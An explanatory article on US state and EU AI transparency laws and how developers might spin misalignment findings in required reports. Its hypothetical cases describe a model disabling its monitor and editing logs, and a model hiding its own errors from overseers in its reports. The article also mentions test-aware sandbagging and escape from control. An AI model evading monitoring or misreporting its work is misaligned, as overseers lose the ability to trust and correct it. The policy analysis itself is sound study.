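# Mandatory AI transparency laws and how developers frame misalignment findings

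## The laws and the choices developers make when reporting misalignment

Mandatory AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish safety documents and to notify a government body when certain things go wrong. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and comparable duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025. Before these rules, a company that caught its own model deceiving its staff could announce it, mention it deep inside a technical document or keep quiet, and no law written for AI limited that choice. The new laws limit it somewhat, but people disagree about how much, and about whether developers will just use their remaining freedom more cleverly.

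### Misalignment findings and who holds them

A misalignment finding is evidence that an AI model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. The standard example is a model deceiving the people who oversee it. Such evidence is usually ambiguous. In a hypothetical case, a company lets an unreleased model write code for the company's engineers while a monitoring program records what the model does. In 12 of 400 long tasks, the model switches the monitor off, finishes the job and switches the monitor back on. In three of those 12, it also edits the log to hide the gap. Nobody is hurt, and no customer has used the model. Perhaps the model treated the monitor as slow software in its way. Or perhaps training has taught it that supervision is an obstacle, and it will do the same thing later when more is at stake. The logs fit both explanations, and the company has to decide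 what to tell people before it knows which is right.

Nobody outside the company could have made this discovery. Outsiders mostly meet a model after release, through a chat window or a paid programming interface. The developer has the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), the training records, the abandoned earlier versions and months of logs from internal use. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature observed that companies study the effects of their own technology internally and that public trust would benefit from access to what they learn. Independent evaluators do test frontier models, but they usually depend on the developer for access, and the developer usually knows more about where to look.

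A developer with such a finding can mislead people by stating a falsehood, such as "our model has never interfered with monitoring," by omitting the finding and publishing everything else, or by reporting the finding accurately but framing it in a misleading way. Framing is the choice of what to include, stress, compare and name, and it need not involve saying anything false. In the invented case, a developer could truthfully write either "In a small number of unusually long tasks, the model temporarily paused a logging tool" or "The model disabled its overseers' surveillance and falsified the record." The second is much more likely to alarm readers and prompt them to contact a legislator.

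Every account frames its subject, so framing is not a fault in itself. Spin is framing that leaves readers with a less accurate view than the evidence supports, and it can play a finding down or up. The sentence about the logging tool plays the finding down by leaving out the edited logs. The sentence about surveillance plays it up by leaving out that the behaviour appeared in 3% of tasks and that the model turned the monitor back on. Spin often relies on omission, but omission deserves separate treatment because the law treats it separately. Leaving out an item that a statute requires is a violation, but leaving out other details may be legal.

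### Why a developer might shade a finding

Developers have the same reasons as any manufacturer to play down a finding. A model that tampers with monitoring is hard to sell to businesses that are being asked to give AI agents access to their files, code and payment systems. If there is an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer can use a written admission that the company knew of a defect. Alarming evidence also attracts regulators. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a recent example in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of frontier AI rules. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. An administration that had opposed AI regulation then briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release. It settled in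 June for a voluntary scheme, but on June 12 it also issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a second model, Fable. The evidence concerned capability rather than misalignment, but a developer watching the episode would still learn that frightening results can lose it customers.

Developers also have less obvious reasons to play a finding up. A model that can deceive its developers sounds capable enough to be worth paying for, and news of it spreads further than a benchmark score. A company known for publishing bad news about itself may also find it easier to recruit researchers and to be trusted by officials, even when it chooses to disclose nothing. Some people suspect that developers advertise danger to bring about rules that burden their rivals, and some of the public record fits that suspicion. In 2023, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models,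 according to CSIS. Anthropic later drafted its own transparency framework and offered it to legislators as a template. *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, a briefing from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that both companies approved of the Illinois law.

That record is equally consistent with an innocent explanation, since a company that sincerely feared its own product would also ask for rules. The rules that passed are also poorly suited to hurting small competitors, because the heavier duties in all three state laws fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Any rival those duties burden is also a large company, and they mostly burden companies that have been publishing less than their peers.

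A reader can't tell from commercial interest alone which way a given account leans, because the same company may want its sales staff to describe the monitor incident as a fixed bug and its research staff to describe it as a landmark discovery. The existence of these incentives doesn't show that any developer has acted on them in a particular case.

### Four points of discretion

A developer makes four choices that affect what the public learns about a model's behaviour: what to test, what to call the result, whether and when to report it, and how to word it. SB 53 bears on all four, and New York and Illinois copied most of its text.

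**What to test.** The statute requires a large frontier developer (one with a model trained on more than 10^26 computing operations and revenue above $500 million) to publish a frontier AI framework, a document stating how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer writes the framework, sets its thresholds and picks the tests. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments it carried out under the framework. If the framework contains no test for tampering with monitors, the developer doesn't have to report on one. The framework must still cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but either a paragraph or a year-long research programme would meet that requirement. In the invented case, the company has a finding only because it ran a monitor and somebody read the logs.

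How a developer classifies a misalignment finding determines which legal duties follow. Engineers can file the episode as an ordinary software fault, but a reporting deadline starts if they call it a critical safety incident, meaning one of the four kinds of event that developers must report. Most of the four involve death, injury or enormous damage. One covers a model that deceives its developer without hurting anybody, subject to conditions that require considerable judgement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* advises companies to make sure their internal procedures can distinguish "a technical bug" from a critical safety incident. This is sensible advice, and it leaves the decision to the company.

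Developers also decide whether a finding bears on catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A company could sincerely conclude that 12 paused monitors have no bearing on a disaster of that size, and then it would not have to include the finding in its transparency report. The choice of terms also affects how readers see a finding. Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean scoring well on a task by means its designer did not intend. The term sounds like a technical nuisance, whereas "cheating",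 which describes much the same conduct, sounds like a character flaw.

**Whether and when to report.** In California, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most misalignment findings will never qualify as one, and the reporting schedule for those depends on product releases. The transparency report is due when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, which means making it available to a third party. If the company in the example scraps its model or keeps it for internal use, no transparency report on that model is due. Developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. That summary is confidential, so California's emergency office might learn of the paused monitors within three months while the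 public never does.

SB 53 leaves developers some choice in how they word their findings. It calls for "summaries" of assessments and their results, and the incident form has room for "a short and plain statement". The law prescribes no format for results and doesn't require a developer to give the number of trials, compare the model with its predecessor or quote what the model wrote. A developer can also choose the context by putting the required material in a longer document such as a system card, its own published account of a model's capabilities, tests and risks. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception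 for reasonable statements made in good faith.

An early choice can make the later ones unnecessary. A developer that never runs a test has no result to name, time or phrase.

### How the laws came about

The state laws grew out of California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have imposed duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He commissioned a group of academics to advise on what should come next. The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to CSIS's summary, the report treats transparency as a key to better safety research and proposes that independent experts test models.

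In July 2025, Wiener rebuilt a pending bill, SB 53, around transparency requirements and whistleblower protections (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The July text also included a requirement to hire a third-party evaluator, but the final version did not. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

New York first passed a stricter law, then amended it to be nearly the same as California's. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that it eventually dropped. The first version of the act banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required annual independent audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments,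 which she signed on March 27, 2026, removed the deployment ban, the audit requirement and the section protecting employees. They also replaced most of the definitions with California's, as the law firm Cooley explained in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

Illinois brought back the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. Three large states are now aligned, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

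CSIS judges that the heaviest of these bills failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had created safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that some of them report too little and too inconsistently, so "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. This history matters for spin because lawmakers made compulsory a type of document that the companies had invented and had years of practice writing.

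The European Union legislated earlier, through a general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act, enacted in June 2024, sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how providers can meet them. The duties began on August 2, 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission can enforce them, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model, only from August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

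The federal government could still undo the US state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Neither an executive order nor a draft bill repeals a state statute, and Cooley advised companies to keep complying until Congress or the courts act. In *Regulating the Frontier* (October 22, 2026), written for the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey counted all three state laws as enacted and called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-moving technology. As of early December 2026, only California's law has taken effect.

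### What each law requires

The table is based on the text of SB 53; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; and the European rules as the Code of Practice applies them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
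| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; safety duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| **Documents due** | Framework; transparency report with each new model; confidential summaries on internal use | As California, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Safety and Security Framework; Model Report before release |
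| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Varies with severity; 2 days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure |
| **Recipient of incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office |
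| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |

In the three states, developers send the 24-hour warning to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police. The requirements for the framework, the summaries of risk assessments, the disclosure statement and the audit apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. That report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to include anything about misalignment.

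Small differences in drafting affect the four choices. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it, which leaves less room for a statement of good intentions. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules. In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, it is enough that the developer has learned enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying its formal conclusion. Illinois also calls for the summaries to be machine-readable, to make a developer's claims about its models easier to verify. The Illinois statute sets no separate date for transparency reports, so on its face that duty begins in January 2027, a year before the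 requirement for the framework that the summaries are supposed to draw on.

A state transparency report is public from the outset, whereas the European Model Report goes to the AI Office. Signatories of the Code submit this safety report before placing a model on the market, and it covers far more than a state report: how the provider identified and analysed each risk, how the model behaves, and what outside evaluators found. The public gets a summary only where publication is needed to reduce risk, and a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one can be exempt even from that. The Code also constrains the choice of tests more than the state laws do. It commits signatories to evaluate a model's behavioural tendencies as well as its capabilities, to include open-ended testing for unexpected properties, and to give independent evaluators free access, in many cases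 to versions with minimal safeguards. European regulators should therefore see more of a misalignment finding than American readers do, though European readers may see less.

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind every provider within its scope. Signing the Code is one recognised way to show compliance, and a company that doesn't sign must show it by other means. The list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one relevant to misalignment, and Meta refused to sign.

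There are three views on how these laws affect spin in developers' reports of misalignment. The first is that the laws reduce it, because developers must publish at set times and on set topics, and may not make misleading statements. The second is that the laws change only the form of the spin, because developers still choose the tests, labels and adjectives, and will now choose them with legal advice. The third and most pessimistic view is that a duty to report problems gives developers a reason to stop looking for them.

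## The case that mandatory reporting narrows the room for spin

Optimists argue that a developer can spin a misalignment finding most easily while it controls whether and when others hear about it, and that reporting laws take away part of that control. The argument assumes that a company required to publish on set topics at set times, and forbidden to mislead, will have fewer ways to leave readers with the wrong impression, even if it becomes no more honest.

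### "Trust but verify"

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models built its 2025 recommendations around the phrase "trust but verify". It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry and no settled norms about what developers should publish. It recommended publication requirements "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers", along with ways for outsiders to check safety claims. The group cited consumer products and energy as fields that showed the benefit of drawing on companies' expertise while independently verifying their claims. It took no position on any bill.

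Senator Scott Wiener announced the expanded SB 53 on July 9, 2025, in a press release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to the release, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety protocols, and writing these into law would "establish a level playing field". This matters for spin because, when disclosure is optional, a developer that publishes an ugly finding looks worse than a rival that has the same finding and keeps quiet. If both have to publish, the candid developer no longer has that disadvantage.

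The idea also appeals to people who are wary of detailed regulation. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute favours mandated transparency partly because it "holds developers to safety commitments". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI, one that starts with structured transparency and builds up evidence from there.

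Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but add that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

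Some of these writers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 working group and helped write the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. Another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, so their new jobs are no reason to dismiss it, but they are closely involved in the subject.

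SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, calls the bill "very light-touch". It notes that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures, although the working group had asked for clear ones, and that legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The optimistic case in California therefore depends heavily on what publication alone can achieve.

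### Why silence can fail, and why it often doesn't

Economic theory gives one reason to expect a lot from publication. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, keeping quiet about bad news doesn't work. Suppose four developers each have one misalignment finding, with severities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the worst. Readers know that every developer has a finding, but not which developer has which. Each developer wants to look as safe as possible, and may keep quiet but can't lie.

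If all four developers keep quiet, readers assume that each has a finding of average severity, 2.5. That makes the developers with severities 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers can then work out that the two silent developers have severities 3 and 4, and they assume an average of 3.5 for each. The developer with severity 3 now looks better if it publishes, so it does. That leaves one silent developer, and readers know its finding has severity 4. Economists call this chain of disclosures unravelling, and it can start without a law.

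The same reasoning applies to vague disclosures. If a developer says only that its finding lies "between 2 and 4", a sceptical reader wonders why it didn't give the exact number and assumes the worst, 4. Under these conditions, developers would gain nothing from spin by omission.

AI companies have disclosed less than the unraveling theory predicts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Almost none had defined how much risk they would accept. If silence were as damaging as the theory implies, more of them would have disclosed this information.

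In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye argued that investors often can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Similarly, a developer that publishes nothing about deception may be withholding a result, or may never have run the test.

The unravelling stops halfway if the example also includes four developers that haven't tested their models. These four have no finding, and the true severity of their problems averages 2.5. The developers with severities 1 and 2 publish as before. The six silent developers are the four that never tested and the two with severities 3 and 4, and their average severity is (4 × 2.5 + 3 + 4) ÷ 6, or about 2.83. The developers with severities 3 and 4 would look worse if they published, so they stay silent.

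Silence protects the worst developer and harms the untested ones, because readers underestimate the worst developer's severity by about 1.17 points and overestimate each untested developer's by about 0.33. The protection also depends on what share of developers have no finding. In this example, the developer with severity 3 stays silent only while more than a third of all developers are untested. Below that share, silence looks suspicious enough that publishing is the better choice. The developer with severity 4 stays silent as long as any developer is untested.

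Mandatory reporting is meant to stop developers from hiding bad findings by staying silent. If every developer has to state what it tested and what it found, those that never tested must say so, and developers with scores of 3 or 4 can no longer pass as untested. The law should then matter most for the worst findings, which voluntary disclosure leaves out, but it can only do this for results that developers have to report. It also leaves untested developers with a score of 2.5, so a developer expecting a 4 might prefer not to test. The most pessimistic view of these laws starts from that incentive.

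### The ban on misleading statements

Grossman's and Milgrom's result assumes that developers can't lie, and SB 53 is meant to make that assumption true. Its false-statement clause bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

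The word "misleading" matters most for spin, because a true sentence can mislead. On its face, the clause also covers statements outside the documents that the law requires, such as blog posts, interviews and testimony. A company therefore risks violating it if it publishes a careful system card and an executive then contradicts the card on a podcast.

In the invented example, the company's model switched off its monitor in 12 of 400 tasks and edited the log in three of them. The company writes that the model "temporarily paused a logging tool" and leaves out the edited logs. California's attorney general could argue that this is a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk, since the framework must cover models that get around oversight and readers would most want to know about the edited logs. The company could answer that pausing a few monitors posed no risk of killing 50 people,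 so the sentence wasn't about catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't settle which is right.

The company would have a second defence, because the clause exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Sincerity alone therefore doesn't excuse a reckless claim. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the exemption was one of several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. A decent argument for it is that researchers are still learning how to test these models and will make honest mistakes, and a company that faced a penalty for each one would say as little as possible.

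The good-faith exemption protects developers most when evidence is ambiguous, as evidence of misalignment usually is. If the logs fit both an innocent and an alarming explanation, a developer that publishes only the innocent one can often say that it believed that explanation and had grounds to. But good faith depends on what people inside the company thought, so the company will struggle to defend describing an episode as "paused a logging tool" if an engineer called it "deception" in a memo.

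The clause constrains the developer's wording more than its other three choices. It also covers labels the developer uses in public, but not a private decision to file an episode as a software fault. It doesn't affect what the developer tests, and it barely affects whether the developer speaks, because silence isn't a statement. It also doesn't expressly require a developer to correct an earlier statement when new evidence undermines it. The clause therefore depends on other duties that force developers to say something. Once a company has to describe its test results, leaving out the worst one can make the whole description misleading.

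### Does the ban reach exaggeration?

The wording doesn't limit the clause to statements that make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer announces that its model tried to escape, but doesn't mention that the test instructions told the model to survive no matter what. Escape from a developer's control is one of the listed kinds of catastrophic risk, so the announcement would be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk because it exaggerates the finding. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted "timely and accurate information", which an exaggerated report doesn't provide, and the act directs courts to construe it liberally to serve its purposes.

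In practice the clause probably restrains exaggeration less than understatement. It covers risk from the developer's own frontier models, which the act defines as models already trained. A chief executive's prediction that AI in general could end civilisation, or that the next generation of models will be uncontrollable, seems to fall outside it. So does a boast about a model's intelligence that is unrelated to the listed kinds of disaster. And when nobody is sure what a finding means, a warning looks prudent, so it would be hard to prove that a developer acted unreasonably by saying that its model might be dangerous.

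The clause may also discourage sincere warnings. One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that the safest way to avoid a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is to avoid the subject. Another user, tlevin, replied that this would be a serious problem if the clause stood alone, but that penalizing bad-faith falsehoods does more good than harm once developers have to make sufficiently detailed statements about catastrophic risk anyway. The first reader answered that nobody has to give interviews or write blog posts, so the incentive to keep quiet remains there.

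Both of them have a point. The reply works for the compulsory documents if they turn out to be detailed. Outside those documents, the good-faith exemption should protect an honest and reasonable warning, but a company's lawyers may still advise against giving one. The public could then hear less hype but also fewer frank remarks from people who know the models well.

### Commitments made before the results come in

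Developers can spin a result more easily when nobody knows what would have counted as a bad one. The framework duty addresses this by making large frontier developers commit in advance. They must describe how they set the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how they respond when a model reaches them, and how they review the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also explain how they identify critical safety incidents and use outside evaluators.

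SB 53 requires developers to comply with the framework they publish. Before the law, a company that broke a voluntary safety promise risked embarrassment, but breaking a commitment in its framework now violates the law. Suppose the invented company's framework had required a senior review whenever a model tampered with monitoring in more than 1% of long tasks. Since the observed rate was 3%, the company could not treat the episode as a minor bug without skipping a review it had publicly promised.

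That example assumes the framework is specific, which the law doesn't require. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer manages catastrophic risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the proper level of detail among the questions California still has to work out. A company that promises to review "significant" oversight problems "as appropriate" has committed itself to hardly anything, and companies have a reason to write this way because vague promises are harder to break.

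A developer can also change its framework. It must review the document at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. So a company that gets an awkward result can still loosen the threshold, release the model, and justify the change up to 30 days later. But readers will be able to compare the dates of the change and the release, and the ban on misleading statements covers the justification because it is a statement about managing catastrophic risk. The developer still decides which modifications are "material", and it doesn't have to mark what changed.

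The European rules allow less time. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) asks signatories to confirm their framework at least two weeks before they place a model on the market. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and justify why those tiers keep the risk acceptable. CSET considers it critical that providers set these criteria beforehand, because they then can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. Signatories can still update the framework, so this is slightly too strong, but they must record how and why it changed in a changelog and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

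The Code and California's law both base their thresholds mainly on capabilities. The Code requires tiers based on what a model can do and lets signatories add its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A model that has become more deceptive without becoming more capable might therefore cross no threshold. Both regimes partly make up for this. The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, and California requires a framework to cover models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

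Advance commitments constrain testing and labelling more than the false-statement clause does, because a developer that has named a test has to run it, and one that has defined a threshold has less freedom to decide later what a result means. They do little to constrain wording. Such duties are also spreading. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted state laws.

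### Results due at every release

Before or when it releases a model, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

This duty comes closest to the mandate in Dye's example. It limits a developer's choice of whether and when to report. The developer must give the result of every test it lists, and it can't release the model first and publish the report later, when the results are no longer news. If its framework names ten tests, a reader can check whether the report covers all ten. A developer that ran none still has to publish a report, and the omission will be obvious.

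The reporting duties apply only to assessments under the framework. If the framework doesn't treat reading ordinary work logs as an assessment, the developer can leave the 12 paused monitors out of the report and still truthfully say that it has summarised every required result. Such surprises may be the most informative misalignment findings, and a duty to report on planned tests is a poor way to catch them.

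A summary can also be very short. SB 53 encourages disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices, but doesn't require them.

### What the EU Code prescribes

The European Model Report leaves much less to the developer's discretion. The table compares its contents with those of a large developer's transparency report in California.

| | California transparency report | EU Model Report |
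|---|---|---|
| **Results** | Summaries of assessments under the framework and their results | All evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks |
| **Methods** | Not specified | How the developer ran and scored each test, and how it drew out the model's full abilities |
| **Raw evidence** | None | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation |
| **Comparisons** | None | Across model versions and test settings, and with humans where applicable |
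| **Intended behaviour** | Intended uses and restrictions | Principles the model should follow, their priority, topics to refuse, and the system prompt |
| **Case for release** | Steps taken to follow the framework | Detailed justification, and foreseeable conditions under which it would fail |
| **Outside evaluators** | Extent of their involvement | Their reports where available, and reasons for choosing them |
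| **Permitted redactions** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Only what national security laws require |

Several of these items block familiar kinds of spin. A developer that wants a model to look good can compare it with a worse predecessor, or quote a score without explaining how generous the scoring was. The Code requires both the comparisons and the scoring method. The description of intended behaviour also helps, because a developer that has already written down how it wants the model to behave will find it harder to explain misbehaviour away as normal.

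The random samples are meant to keep regulators from depending on examples picked by the developer, but five is a small number. If the 400 tasks in the invented case had been a formal evaluation, five random samples would have had only about a 14% chance of including any of the 12 episodes. Regulators would need nearly 90 samples for a 95% chance. Samwald and colleagues provide for this by letting the AI Office ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples and by requiring signatories to hand over any particular record that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk. The second provision would cover the edited logs if the developer agreed that they were material.

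The Code lists sources of risk for signatories to consider, including misalignment with human intent, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems. It calls for testing rigorous enough that others could reproduce the results. Signatories also have to reduce the chance that a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, since a test that found no problems for that reason would mislead the developer as well as everyone else.

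The Model Report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. For a provider's most capable models, an update is due at least every six months, with some exceptions, and near misses can trigger an earlier one. But if the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the signatory supplies an interim report that justifies the release and describes any changes to the wider risk landscape, but doesn't have to include test results. Regulators may therefore have the developer's argument that the model is safe for up to three weeks before they get the evidence they need to check it.

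On paper, the Model Report still comes closer than any American document to what the optimists want, because it constrains all four choices. Its main limitation, which CSET regrets, is that the public may see little of it. A developer could give the AI Office a full account of the paused monitors and give customers only the sentence about the logging tool. That would be risky, because the full account would show what the company knew when it wrote the gentler one, and evidence of that kind defeats a claim of good faith in California. But the AI Office has to keep the Model Report confidential, so California's attorney general would first have to find out what was in it.

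## The case that mandatory reporting only changes the form of the spin

Sceptics accept that the new laws make developers publish more, but doubt that readers end up better informed. The developer still picks the tests, sets the pass mark, decides how much detail to give and writes the document. A company with good lawyers can make all of these choices in its own favour without printing a false sentence or missing a deadline.

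*California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026), a Stanford Law School post published two weeks after SB 53 took effect, objects that the law expects companies to describe what they do, not to prove that it works. SB 53 doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe a test or stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own evaluations. The post scores the law against a set of principles for AI oversight and gives it an average of 1.75 out of 5. Stanford's companion piece, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, says the law delivers "disclosure of intentions".

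The scores are one writer's judgements, and the lowest is for the handling of training data, which SB 53 was not meant to regulate. The word "intentions" is also a little unfair, since a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. But the company decides how much to promise in that framework, and the duty to comply covers only what it promised.

### Three true summaries of one finding

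Suppose a company is about to release a model. Under its framework, the company has to check whether the model gets around human oversight, and a rate below 2% is acceptable. Staff give the model 200 ordinary internal engineering tasks and compare its reports with the logs. The reports are accurate in 197 runs. In the other three, the model corrupts a data table, notes the damage in its written reasoning and leaves it out of its report to its overseers. In one of those three, it also writes in its reasoning that the overseers would reject the work if they knew. Staff restore all three tables from backups. The company's previous model hid one error in 200 runs.

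Each of the following summaries is literally true.

| Effect on the reader | Published summary | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reassured** | "Across 200 internal runs, the model's reports to its overseers were accurate 98.5% of the time. Staff found every exception and repaired the effects." | Summarises the result, but could be misleading |
| **Alarmed** | "The model concealed its own errors from its overseers three times as often as its predecessor. In one case it reasoned that they would reject its work if they knew." | Summarises the result; a weaker case that it misleads |
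| **Uninformed** | "We assessed the model's behaviour under oversight on a range of internal tasks. The results were within the limits set in our framework." | May not count as a summary of results; hardly misleading |

The reassuring version gives the right rate, but "98.5% accurate" sounds like a measure of how careful the model was. Few readers would guess that the model had noted its errors and left them out. If accused of violating the false-statement clause, the company could argue that it published the rate and, as with the paused monitors, that the episode was too minor to concern catastrophic risk. The second defence is weaker here because the company put this test in a framework about catastrophic risk. A court could accept or reject these arguments, and many companies would take that risk.

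The alarming version leaves out the rate, the backups and the fact that staff caught every case. Its comparison of the two models is also nearly worthless, because if both were equally prone to hiding errors, chance alone would split four episodes three to one or more unevenly about 62% of the time. The alarming version is still probably the safer of the two in court, since a warning can be seen as caution.

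A company that uninformatively reports only that its results were "within the limits" risks violating a different duty, SB 53's requirement to summarize the results. The attorney general could argue that the phrase isn't a summary. The company would answer that passing is a result, and the statute sets no minimum level of detail.

In Europe, none of the three would qualify as a Model Report, because each leaves out results, methods or records required by the Code, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. All three would probably qualify as the public summary, which needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results. The Code's safety chapter does not ban misleading public statements.

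A fair summary would be about as long as any of these: "In 3 of 200 runs (previous model: 1 of 200), the model noted an error and omitted it from its report; staff found all three by checking logs." No American statute requires a developer to choose this wording over the others.

### What legislators took out of SB 53

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made some of this harder. The table lists the main changes relevant to spin, taken from two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The first row comes from the committee's account of the amendments it adopted earlier in 2025, and the rest come from its September list of ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

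| Subject | Earlier text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| **Crossing a capability threshold** | Developer must disclose it and document its response | Developer summarises assessments and results |
| **Risk assessments of models in internal use** | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| **Independent audits** | Required from 2030 | None |
| **Misleading statements** | Banned | Banned unless made in good faith and reasonable |
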